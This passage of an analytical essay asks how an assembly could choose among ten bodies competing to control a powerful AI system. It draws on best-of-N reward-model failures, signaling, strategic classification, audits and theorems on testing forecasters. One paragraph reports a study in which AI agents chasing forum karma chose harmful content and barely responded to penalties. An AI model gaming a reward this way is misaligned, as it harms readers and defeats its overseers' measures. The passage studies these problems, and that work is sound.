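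Small contests are fairly safe from flaws that affect only the highest scores. Gui and colleagues show that a contest among *N* candidates depends mostly on how well the measure works in the top 1/*N* of scores, so a flaw that affects only the top 1% would seldom matter to an assembly with ten entries. But a body that submits the most promising of 10,000 AI-written drafts has already run a contest of 10,000, even though the assembly sees only one entry. Testing the criterion on a small field wouldn't reveal the flaw, since Gui and colleagues prove that testing a measure on one set of candidates can't establish that it is safe for a larger set.

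Gui and colleagues checked 13 scoring models on five kinds of task and found this failure in six of the 65 combinations. In those six, all of which involved writing computer code, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. In one of them, picking the highest-scoring of two answers worked about six percentage points better than picking the highest-scoring of 32. Failures were rare, but the answers were not written to fool the scorer.

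Two other results concern how strongly a selector can optimize for a measure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the highest-scoring of *N* outputs avoids the most severe failures, provided extreme scores become rare quickly enough, while a standard method of training a model to score well does not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a measure, unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. With weaker optimization, even a crude measure can improve on the present state of affairs, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". This supports optimizing only weakly for imperfect scores, but it doesn't establish how much optimization is too much.

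### Who games hardest

With only ten entrants, the correlation between gaming and quality matters more than the tails. The simpler of the two main reasons to expect a negative correlation is that time spent on rehearsal is not available for deliberation. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models workers who divide their effort between creative work, which their employer wants, and routine work that raises their measured output. The least able do no creative work with or without a contest, but a contest makes them do more routine work. If competition is strong enough, even the most able have to do more of it, so gaming rises throughout the field.

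The other reason is that the prize is worth more to someone who intends to abuse it. Suppose an honest candidate and a dishonest one make the same promises and have the same chance of winning. The dishonest one would keep more of the spoils, so has reason to spend more on getting the job.

*Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk* (Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider, 2020) tested this in a laboratory. Participants invested money to become their party's candidate, and the two candidates then made non-binding promises to give voters a share of a sum that the winner would control. The researchers asked everyone beforehand what they would promise and what they would really hand over, so they could compare the people who won the nomination with those who lost.

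When voters couldn't see the investments, candidates who invested more told bigger lies and handed over less. Voters received about 9% less than they would have without this effect, which is a limited loss. When voters could see the investments, the link between investing and lying was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because investing heavily would have exposed a dishonest candidate. Not all the differences between the two versions were significant, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than that transparency fixes it.

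Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Fehrler and colleagues cite a study in which Indian students who cheated in an experiment were more interested in government jobs, and a similar Danish study that found the opposite. Janezic and Gallego offered Spanish mayors a personalised report if they flipped a coin and it came up heads. Far more mayors reported heads than chance would explain, and those who reported tails were less likely to win re-election. The share of liars is a solid finding because a fair coin's odds are known. The link with re-election is weaker because honest mayors also report heads half the time, and a critique on the blog erikgahner.dk disputes the statistics behind it.

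Research on leadership suggests that people who are good at getting chosen as leaders are often no better at leading. *Narcissism and Leadership*, a review that pools earlier studies, finds that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but are neither better nor worse at the job. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* (Lei, Wang and Pinto, 2023) pools 55 samples on self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting how one comes across to suit the audience. People who do this a lot are more likely to become leaders, and others rate them as more effective, though their subordinates typically do not. Judges assessing a deliberative body are in much the same position as a boss assessing an ambitious employee.

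Psychopathic traits come closer to a case in which selection favours the people it should exclude. According to a summary that the Society for Personality and Social Psychology published of a 2019 review by Landay, Harms and Credé, organisations are failing to screen people with these traits out of leadership, at least among men. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another review, which associates these traits with poorer work and more harmful behaviour.

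But unpleasant people don't always get ahead. Cameron Anderson and colleagues, in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (2020), measured people's personalities before they started work and their power at work about 14 years later. The disagreeable ones had no advantage. According to Medical Xpress, aggression did help them, but they lost as much by being ungenerous to colleagues. This is encouraging for places where people work together for years. A deliberative body on trial for a few weeks has less time to make enemies, and Anderson cautions that the study doesn't directly address elections.

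The best evidence that political competition can select for ability comes from Sweden. Economists had predicted the reverse, since able people give up better careers to enter politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records on everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010, including intelligence and leadership scores from the army's tests of young men. Ability rose at every step, from unsuccessful council candidates to councillors, then to mayors and members of parliament. Politicians were also more able than their siblings, so family privilege can't explain the result.

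Swedish parties appear to promote their more capable members, but this may offer the founding assembly little reassurance, because its contest would lack two features of the Swedish system. First, the parties have years to observe their members. Of the members of parliament elected in 2010, 72% had previously won a seat on a municipal council for the same party. Second, running for local office costs a candidate almost nothing, which removes much of the advantage of those willing to spend heavily. The Swedish data also measure competence, and a power-seeking body may be very competent. Able people are probably better at both gaming and deliberating, which raises *r*, while people with bad intentions have more reason to game, which lowers it. The assembly has no obvious way to find out which effect is larger among its ten applicants.

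### Competition that repeats

The assembly will hold its contest once, but scientists, hospitals and political parties compete year after year. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, argues that measures used in repeated competition become corrupt even when many of the people involved can see it happening and dislike it. One of his examples is the size of scientific studies, which is easier to explain by the need to publish than by a wish to find the truth.

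Braganza's model represents the measure and the social goal as two directions with an angle between them. At 60 degrees, effort aimed entirely at the measure still achieves half as much for society as effort aimed straight at the goal. At 90 degrees it achieves nothing, and beyond that it does harm. Competitors keep adjusting their effort as they see one another's scores. Some of those with low scores drop out, and slightly altered copies of successful competitors replace them. Practices that score well therefore spread, even if nobody chose them for that reason. This could affect the assembly too if its ten applicants survived earlier contests for funding and attention.

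The word "inevitable" in Braganza's title overstates what the model shows. Corruption in the model settles at a level that depends on how informative the measure is about the goal and how strongly people want to do their jobs well for their own sake, and that level could be low. Braganza also accepts that competition makes people work harder and helps to identify talent, with effort highest when competition is moderate. He admits that much of the evidence for corruption comes from interviews, editorials and surveys, and that individual studies are hard to interpret.

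In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for karma, the points that posts earn on a discussion site. The agents that chose harmful content least often tended to finish highest, and nine of the ten would have done better had they chosen none. The site also penalised agents by removing posts, so its scoring took some account of harm. But the agents learned little from the penalties. They chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one.

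*Performance Manipulation* is more hopeful than Braganza about redesigning the contest. It treats the gap between the measure and the goal as hard to close, but argues that a better contest can reduce the extra distortion from competition. For example, a designer can change the number of prizes. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that contestants waste more on impressing the judge when there are more contestants or fewer prizes, and the founding assembly has ten applicants for one job.

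## Can rules and penalties make entrants reveal their quality?

The effort entrants put into impressing a judge can be evidence of their quality if only good entrants find it worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in the 1970s, using education as his example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains his model. In it, employers can't see how productive applicants are, and schooling teaches nothing useful, but productive people find it easier. If employers pay more to anyone with a certain amount of schooling, and that amount is in the right range, only productive people will get it.

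Suppose the founding assembly asks each body to decide ten practice cases in public, with full reasons, and gives the job to any body that does so, ignoring competition for now. Each case takes a good body 2 units of effort. It takes a bad body 5, because the bad body has to stage a deliberation that it wouldn't otherwise hold. The job is worth 30 units to either of them, so the good body does the ten cases for 20 units, while the bad body, which would need 50, stays away. Any requirement from 6 to 15 cases would separate them, and 6 would do so with the least effort.

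If the value of the job doubles to 60, it exceeds the 50 units the bad body spends on ten cases. Both bodies then complete the cases, and the assembly can't tell them apart. Requiring any number of cases from 12 to 30 would separate them again. The requirement can therefore still work with a bigger prize, as long as the assembly can increase it. But an assembly with a nearly finished AI system may not have time for 30 cases.

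A worse problem arises if the job is worth more to the bad body than to the good one. Suppose it is worth 90 to the bad body and 30 to the good one. A requirement must be at least 18 cases to keep the bad body out, but the good body gives up after 15, so no requirement works. In this example the bad body's costs are 2.5 times the good body's, so the signal can separate them only if the job is worth less than 2.5 times as much to the bad body. A body that plans to abuse its authority may well value the job more than that.

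A signal's meaning also depends on what the selector expects. In Spence's model, if employers think schooling is unrelated to productivity, nobody gets any, so the employers never find out otherwise. Employers may also expect different amounts of schooling from equally productive men and women. An assembly could similarly demand more practice cases from religious leaders than from equally good scientists.

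A signal that once took effort can also become easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, applicants for one-off jobs send employers a short written proposal with their price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before AI writing tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring took effort, and the people who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. Once the tools were common, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the old market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

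Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the site gave some of its members a tool that wrote cover letters in one click. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and it fell even for letters written without the tool. Employers turned to workers' past records on the site, which are harder to fake but favour established workers over newcomers. The study found no change in overall hiring or job completion over the next five months. Employers coped because they had these records, but a founding assembly comparing newly formed bodies would have none.

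### When some entrants are better at gaming

In Spence's model, bad entrants find the signal harder to produce because they are bad. In practice, skill at producing a signal may have little to do with quality. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody rewarded it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. A high score could come from either. As the stakes rise, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. Scores can also become less informative when more people see them, so the assembly might regret letting funders and newspapers use its marks to rank the ten bodies.

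Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what a selector should do about this. They write an entrant's score as

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *η* is the score the entrant would get without gaming, *γ* is its gaming ability, *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate, and *β* is how strongly the selector's decision responds to the score. The selector gives each entrant an amount of something, such as credit or a place in a search ranking, and wants that amount to match *η*.

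In their main example, *m* is 1, and *η* and *γ* are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The selector's average squared error is then (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term is the error from ignoring real differences between entrants, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming. A selector that takes scores at face value (*β* = 1) has an error of 1, the same as if it ignored them (*β* = 0). If it keeps re-estimating how much weight the scores deserve as the entrants adapt, it settles at a weight of about 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. It does best by committing in advance to a weight of about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29.

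Committing to a lower weight helps because 0.68 is already the best weight for the scores that entrants produce in response to it. Moving slightly below it therefore loses very little accuracy, while reducing the reward for gaming makes the scores reflect quality more closely. But the commitment is hard to keep. Once entrants have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight for their scores is 0.74, so the selector will want to raise it. Entrants who expect this will game more from the start.

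In this example, the commitment cuts the error by only about 9%, and most of the benefit comes from simply allowing for gaming. Commitment can matter far more when the worst entrants are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which a selector who keeps re-estimating does hardly better than one who ignores the scores, while one who commits is almost perfectly accurate.

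The founding assembly can't copy this advice directly, because it has only one job to give. Multiplying all ten scores by 0.59 leaves the same body on top. To make the score count for less, the assembly has to let something else affect the choice. For example, it could give the job to the top scorer with 60% probability and otherwise draw lots among all ten. That would remove 40% of the reward for coming first, but it would sometimes give authority to a body that scored badly. The delegates would also have to honour the draw after seeing who had won the trial, and because they meet only once, they have no reputation for keeping such promises.

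Frankel and Kartik's advice can reverse if the selector values the skill that goes into gaming, and there is evidence that this happens with exams. Between 2009 and 2017, Brazil's federal universities switched at different times to admitting students using a national exam originally used to measure school quality. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, compared similar students for whom the exam did and did not decide admission. Higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school students by about 10%. They also raised the correlation between scores and later success at college by roughly 10–30%, apparently because students prepared by learning a broad range of useful skills.

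Preparing for the assembly's trial could be useful too, if it taught members to weigh evidence, but rehearsing a change of mind teaches them to fake one. To find out which signals can be faked, the assembly could borrow a method from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), in which people were hired to game parts of a scoring model, to measure how much more they did so when the rewards rose. The assembly could hire actors to sit its trial before any real entrant did. But the actors would be working for a fee, so an entrant seeking power could game the trial at least as much as they did.

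### Raising the bar

A selector can demand a higher score when the score is gameable, instead of giving it less weight. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a game in which a Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant then decides whether to change what the Jury sees. The Contestant does so whenever acceptance is worth more than the effort or money the change takes. In one example, children from homes with many books do well at school, but if a school uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

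Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth $500 to every family, and books cost $10 each. No family will buy more than 50 books to get in, so the school should require 150. Families that started with 100 or more will buy enough to reach 150, and the others will give up. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, although many of their parents had to buy books only to qualify.

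For costs that work like this, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule. For costs in general, finding one is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves the same even for a rule that is only locally optimal. For an assembly with ten entrants, the bigger concern is whether it knows the costs. Hardt and colleagues' method did well on spam reviews from a Brazilian website when the cost estimates were only roughly right. That doesn't show it would work with estimates that were off by a factor of a hundred, and the assembly could easily be that wrong about an entrant with AI help that nobody knew of.

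Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) point out in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that raising the pass mark can also fail when scores have a maximum. Suppose the assembly wants to pass bodies with a quality of at least 60, and faking each extra point costs 1 unit. If passing is worth 20 units, a pass mark of 80 achieves this. If passing is worth 60, the pass mark would have to be 120, but the judges can't give more than 100.

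Adding some chance to the result can help. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta have studied tests whose results people can falsify, and Frankel and Kartik cite their work on the benefits of noisy tests. In our example, the assembly could announce that a body scoring 100 will pass two times in three and that every other body will fail. Reaching 100 is then worth 40 units on average, so it is just worth faking the missing points for a body of quality 60 but not for one of quality 59. Alternatively, the assembly could pass everyone who scores 100 and, at random, one in three of the rest, which weakens the temptation to fake because a body with an honest low score might still pass.

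Both versions distinguish good bodies from bad ones only because most good bodies exaggerate their scores, and both include errors by design. These errors increase with the prize. If passing were worth 4,000 units, a perfect score could raise a body's chance of passing by only one percentage point before bad bodies started faking it, so the test would be little different from a lottery.

An entrant can also mislead the judges without faking anything, by recording many sessions and submitting the best. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2016) shows that this may help or hurt the judge, depending on how common extreme results are and what the judge believed beforehand. In one case it makes no difference to the judge and only wastes the entrant's money on collecting extra results.

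### Checking what entrants say

The assembly could also investigate the entrants, but a thorough investigation takes time and money. The economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman have studied how to choose among self-interested candidates when checking is costly. A small example shows how effective limited checking can be.

Suppose each of ten bodies knows its own quality, and the assembly knows only that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. An investigation always reveals the truth, but it is as bad for the assembly as losing 32 points of quality. The assembly names one body as the default and asks all ten to state their quality. If none of the other nine claims more than 80, the assembly appoints the default without investigating. Otherwise, it investigates whichever body made the highest claim and appoints that body if the claim was true.

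Nobody gains by exaggerating under this rule, because an inflated claim can win only by being the highest, and then the assembly investigates it. The threshold is 80 because an investigation is worthwhile only if it raises average quality by more than 32. Appointing the default without a check gives an average quality of 50. If the best rival has quality *t*, finding out which of the two is better gives an average of 50 + *t*²/200, so the improvement exceeds 32 only when *t* is above 80. With nine rivals, the assembly needs no investigation about 13% of the time and never needs more than one.

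The only punishment is losing a job that the liar would not have won honestly, so this rule works no matter how valuable the job is. But it needs a perfect investigation. If investigators missed one lie in a hundred, a body of quality 30 would lose nothing by claiming 99 and might win, so every bad body would try it. The rule also needs something that investigators can verify. Nobody can verify how well a body will deliberate in office, though investigators could find out who pays its members or whether it drafted its conclusions before hearing the witnesses.

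Sometimes the assembly learns a winner's true quality only after work has started. Tymofiy Mylovanov and Andriy Zapechelnyuk have studied how to choose when penalties are limited. Suppose the assembly always discovers a false claim eventually, but can then take back only 60% of what the job was worth. A weak body that wins by claiming to be strong keeps the other 40%. To remove the incentive to lie, the assembly must give a body that admits it is weak at least 40% of a strong one's chance of winning. In a large field where half the bodies are strong, a strong one then wins at most 71% of the time. If the assembly can take back only 10%, that maximum drops to 53%. If it can take back nothing, it must give every body the same chance, which is equivalent to drawing lots.

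An assembly without its own investigators would have to ask outside experts, some of whom might secretly favour one of the bodies. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* shows that seeking a second opinion can leave the assembly knowing less. Suppose honest experts report whether a body is poor, fair or excellent, while biased experts always want the assembly to think it excellent. If the assembly asks another expert whenever it hears "excellent", a biased expert may say "fair" to end the questioning. That makes "fair" less believable, and in the model honest experts end up giving vaguer reports. When most experts are honest, the assembly can learn more by promising to ask only one. The model is very simple, as Thordal-Le Quement admits, and assumes that every expert knows the truth.

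### How much checking is enough

A check that sometimes fails can still deter gaming if being caught is costly enough. An entrant that cares only about its expected gain will stay honest when

chance of a check × chance that the check finds the fake × loss if caught ≥ gain from faking

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive a version of this condition that combines the first two terms into a single chance of being caught. The loss includes the prize the entrant would otherwise have won, plus any penalty. The gain is measured against the entrant's best honest option, which determines whether deterrence leads the entrant to improve or just to stay out.

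In the paper's main example, a loan applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by overstating personal assets, which costs 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so being caught leaves a cheater 2 units worse off than getting away with it. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, and the applicant fakes. If it catches 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, and the applicant earns the credential. Only the detection rate differs between the two cases, so a selector who sees a lot of gaming may be able to keep the same signal and check it more often.

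Power-seeking entrants are harder to reform. Suppose that faking a good trial costs 10 units, and a body caught faking loses the job and pays a penalty of 50. A capable body could win honestly by spending 40 units on better deliberation. A power-seeking body can't win honestly, because deliberating well in office would mean giving up what it wants the job for. If they aren't caught, the capable body saves 30 units by faking, while the power-seeking body gains the value of the job minus 10. These are the chances of being caught that would deter each body.

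| Value of the job | Capable body | Power-seeking body |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 99.4% |

If the assembly checks half the bodies and each check finds 60% of fakes, the chance of being caught is 30%. That deters the capable body in every row and the power-seeking one in none. Raising the stakes makes the capable body more careful, because it has more to lose and an honest way to get it. (This assumes that honest work guarantees a win. If it succeeds only half the time, even the capable body needs a chance of being caught of 50% or a little more.)

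To make up for weak checks, a penalty would have to be very harsh. With a 30% chance of being caught and a job worth 10,000 units, it would have to be about 23,300 units, more than twice the value of the job. It is hard to think of a lawful punishment that would harm a group twice as much as lasting control over a powerful AI system would benefit it.

Harsh penalties also hurt innocent entrants when a check wrongly flags them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties and more checks. Once a check is strong enough to deter gaming, making it stronger only produces more false accusations, and eventually honest applicants stop applying. In a contest for power, rivals would have a strong incentive to encourage false accusations against one another.

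The same penalty also hurts some entrants more than others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when a selector checks everyone at the same rate, it first deters those with the most to lose, and that deterring the rest may not be worth the expense. An old religious council could lose a reputation built over centuries, whereas a front organisation created for the contest can dissolve. To deter an entrant, the selector must also make every way of cheating unprofitable, so checking a body's witness list does little good if the body can secretly pay its members instead.

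### When the winner controls the penalty

All these calculations assume that the selector can still punish the winner. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's selector commits to its checks and penalties in advance, and nothing the applicant does can change them. That is reasonable for a bank, because lying about income doesn't give a borrower control of the bank. But the founding assembly's winner could use its control over the AI system to dismiss the investigators, rewrite the rules or ignore the verdict.

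The condition therefore also needs to include, for any check after the handover, the chance that someone can still enforce the penalty. If later checks would catch 90% of fakes but someone could still enforce the penalty only one time in five, the chance of punishment is 18%. It may be even lower for the most dangerous entrants, since those best at fooling judges may also be good at removing them. Entrants respond to their own estimate of the risk, so an overconfident group might cheat even when the true odds are against it.

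The assembly would do better to finish its checks before it hands over anything, while it can still withhold the job. It could also choose whom to check at random, as some governments do with audits. But as the table shows, withholding a very valuable job deters a power-seeking body only if the checks almost never fail. There may also be nothing for the checks to find, because a body could truthfully report its funding, hear its witnesses with an open mind and deliberate well throughout the trial while its leaders privately intend to ignore all of this once they have the job. Investigators can compare a claim about the past with the evidence, but they would need a confession or a leaked plan to expose that intention.

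## Can a track record expose an entrant that knows nothing?

Because entrants can rehearse a debate, the founding assembly might ask its ten bodies to deliberate on questions that later events beyond their control will answer, such as whether a drought will end by June or a vaccine will pass its trial, and to give a probability for each. A body that weighs evidence well should forecast well, and the assembly can compare the forecasts with what happened without trusting anyone's account of their motives.

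### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, the events it calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and so on. Say a body makes 20 forecasts. Ten times it says 80%, and eight of those events happen. Ten times it says 30%, and three happen. This is a perfect record. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure departures from perfection with a calibration score:

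*K* = the average, over all forecasts, of (forecast − how often events given that forecast happened)²

Here *K* is 0. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that anyone who forecasts the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run, so real experts will pass a long enough test of this kind. But because 11 of the 20 events happened, a body that said 55% all 20 times would also score 0 without telling the assembly anything about which events to expect.

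That body would still need to know the overall frequency beforehand. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that even a forecaster without this knowledge will be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, if it randomizes its forecasts in a suitable way.

The forecaster needs the randomness because an opponent who knew its fixed rule could make it rain whenever the rule gave a chance below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecaster's record would be terrible. The opponent can't do this if it has to choose the weather before the forecaster tosses its coin.

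One way to build such a forecaster is to let it forecast only in steps of ten percentage points and keep a running tally, for each step, of how far the number of rainy days is above or below what those forecasts implied. It needs no other information about the weather. If the tally for some step is exactly on target, it uses that step. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring steps where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one, because the 0% tally can only err through too much rain and the 100% tally only through too little. Suppose it has rained 6 times too often after forecasts of 40% and 3 times too rarely after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster then says 40% with a probability of one in three and 50% with a probability of two in three. Rain would worsen the tally if the forecast was 40% and improve it if the forecast was 50%, and a dry day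 would do the reverse. With these odds, the two effects nearly cancel out on average whether or not it rains, and finer steps reduce the remaining error.

Foster and Hart say that this result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. It helps someone who only wants to be calibrated. But if a body knew that calibration would be the test, a perfect score gives an assembly almost no evidence that the body understands anything.

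### Why the problem is general

Perhaps calibration is just a weak test. In the literature on testing experts, a tester, Alice, evaluates a self-proclaimed expert, Bob, who presents a theory that gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. For each theory, Alice decides which sequences would count against it. She doesn't want to fail an honest expert, so she requires that any theory, if true, pass with high probability, such as 99%.

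A test with a single outcome shows how someone who knows nothing can pass. Bob has to say how likely each of 100 towns is to have the most rain next month, and Alice fails him if the rainiest town is the one he rated least likely. The least likely of 100 towns has at most a 1% chance, so a true theory passes at least 99% of the time. If Bob knows nothing about the weather, he can pick a town at random and rate it least likely. Whatever the weather does, his chance of having picked the rainiest town is 1%, so he also passes 99% of the time.

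Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that something similar is possible for every test that uses a limited amount of data. Suppose Alice is willing to accept a chance ε of failing a true theory. The proof treats the test as a game.

1. Nature chooses the process that generates the data, and Bob chooses a theory. Bob's payoff is his chance of passing.
2. If Bob could see Nature's choice, he would announce the true process and pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
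3. Nature gains nothing by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin to decide between two processes, the coin toss and the chosen process together make up a third process, and Bob could announce that one.
4. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928, says that in games like this a player who can randomize loses nothing by moving first. So there is a random mixture of theories that gives Bob a chance of at least 1 − ε − δ against every process, where δ is as small as he likes.
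5. Some processes produce one particular sequence with certainty. The guarantee covers these too, so Bob passes with that probability on every sequence.

In symbols, if *V* is Bob's chance of passing, *ζ* his mixture of theories and *μ* Nature's process, then

max over *ζ* of (min over *μ* of *V*) = min over *μ* of (max over *ζ* of *V*) ≥ 1 − ε

The δ covers cases in which Bob can get as close as he likes to the maximum without reaching it.

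A real expert may still have a better chance than Bob. Someone who knows that one of the 100 towns is in a desert can rate it least likely and be almost certain to pass. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) points out that the ignorant forecaster only has to pass as often as the hypothetical nature that passes the test least often. But Alice can't tell from a single pass whether Bob's chance was 99% or 99.99%.

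A longer trial doesn't remove the problem. Bob can choose any number of periods in advance and find a mixture that will probably survive that long. He may eventually fail, but probably not before the founding assembly has to choose.

The theorem shows that a suitable mixture exists but not how to construct it, a practical weakness that Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) acknowledge in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*. Bob has a simple recipe for passing a calibration test, but he may not have one for a more complicated test. He also needs to know the test. Alice can't get around him by drawing a test at random from a list he knows, at least if every test on the list looks only at the forecasts he actually makes, because Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) prove in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that he can prepare for the whole draw. Keeping the list secret might help, but the founding assembly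 has to publish its criterion, and a secret test would give its designer a good deal of power over the result.

### Tests that can fail an impostor

Alice can do better by asking for Bob's whole theory, including what he would have forecast after every sequence that didn't occur. If he forecasts ten yes-or-no events one after another, she sees ten probabilities, but his whole theory contains 1,023. For thirty events, it contains more than a billion. In 2006 Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed that a test can use this extra information to defeat every random mixture. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

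Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that doesn't need this assumption. It starts with a fixed list of infinite sequences, such as all those that contain only zeros from some point on. For each sequence on the list, Alice finds a length such that, under Bob's theory, the data are extremely unlikely to match the sequence for that long and then depart from it. She repeats this with smaller and smaller probabilities, and fails Bob if, at every level, the data match some sequence on the list for the required length and then depart from it. A true theory has zero probability of failing. But for any mixture Bob might use, there are sequences on which he is certain to fail.

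Suppose Alice pays Bob 1 unit for his theory and fines him 10 if it fails her test. If the test fails 1% of true theories, an expert expects to gain 0.9. If the test is also manipulable, an ignorant Bob can expect about the same, so he accepts the contract too. Under Olszewski and Sandroni's test, his worst case is a loss of 9, and he will refuse if he judges contracts by their worst case. A body that wants power badly enough to fake a trial is unlikely to be that cautious.

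Even this test can't guarantee that Bob will fail by any particular date. The sequences on which he fails form a large set in a topological sense, but they may have almost no probability. If Alice assigns definite probabilities to the sequences, Bob can avoid failing on a set to which she gives nearly all the probability. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail their test, and they don't recommend using it.

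A different approach is to rule out some theories in advance. If Alice is sure that it rains each day with the same unknown probability, she can ask Bob for that probability and compare it with the frequency of rain over 1,000 days. If she allows a gap of up to four percentage points, the true probability passes about 99% of the time and an ignorant guess about 8%.

If Alice also admits theories in which Nature first draws the probability of rain at random, Bob can say that every value is equally likely and revise his forecasts as the days go by. Sandroni and Shmaya show that the impossibility theorem then applies in full with finite data, although with infinite data they can construct a test that defeats him. The proof depends on its third step, which works whenever a random choice between admissible theories is itself admissible, so Alice has to exclude some of these mixtures.

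Alice may not have to exclude many theories. In one of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples, the tester excludes only those close to one particular theory and can still expose an ignorant expert within a limited time. Pomatto (2021) studies which classes of theories make such tests possible. But if the truth lies outside the theories Alice allows, she will reject an honest expert who knows it. Physics may justify ruling out some theories of the weather, but nobody knows enough about the effects of handing a powerful AI system to a religious council to rule out theories about them.

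Alice may also be able to rely on Bob's limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra devised a test that is based only on the forecasts Bob makes but takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. This could stop an ordinary charlatan, but the assembly would have to make sure that no entrant had more computing power than the test allowed for.

Passing an ignorant expert sometimes does little harm. Sandroni and Shmaya note that if the probability of rain is drawn once and then stays fixed, an initially ignorant forecaster will learn from the data until his forecasts are close to an informed expert's. A test that failed him for his initial ignorance would reject advice that had become about as good.

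### Comparing forecasters with one another

Alice learns more by testing two forecasters together. The Brier score shows that the body in the calibration example that said 80% and 30% was more useful than the one that always said 55%. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The first body scores 0.185 and the second about 0.248. A score of 0.185 means little on its own, because it could be poor for easy questions and superb for hard ones, but comparing scores on the same questions shows which forecaster did better.

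*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The test divides the probability one forecaster gave to what happened in each round by the probability the other gave, and multiplies these ratios together over time. For any level of confidence, a fixed number of rounds, which doesn't depend on the true probabilities, is enough to identify the informed forecaster. The only exception, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) explain in *On comparison of expert*, is when the uninformed forecaster's predictions are close to the informed one's.

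To see why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, suppose a fair coin decides each night whether it will rain the next day, and an ignorant forecaster always says 50%. If Alice were testing him alone, she would have to pass him, because 50% a day correctly describes the process. But if a rival can see the coin and correctly says 100% or 0% every day, the likelihood ratio in the rival's favour doubles daily and exceeds 1,000 after ten days. Random weather can now expose the ignorant forecaster because his rival knows each outcome in advance.

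Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, get a similar result by extending calibration. Their test looks at all the periods in which, say, one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%, and checks how often unemployment rose. That frequency can't be both 40% and 30%, so if the two keep disagreeing, at least one of them must fail. A true expert always passes in the long run, whatever the others do. For any strategy a false expert might use against a true one, the processes on which he has any chance of passing form a small set, in the same topological sense as before.

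All of this relies on at least one forecaster being informed. *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) shows that two forecasters who know nothing can both pass a comparative test without coordinating, even with unlimited data. This doesn't contradict Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who assume that one of the two knows the truth. Two false experts can't both manipulate Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test, but it also fails some true experts. The founding assembly can't be sure that even one of its ten bodies is informed.

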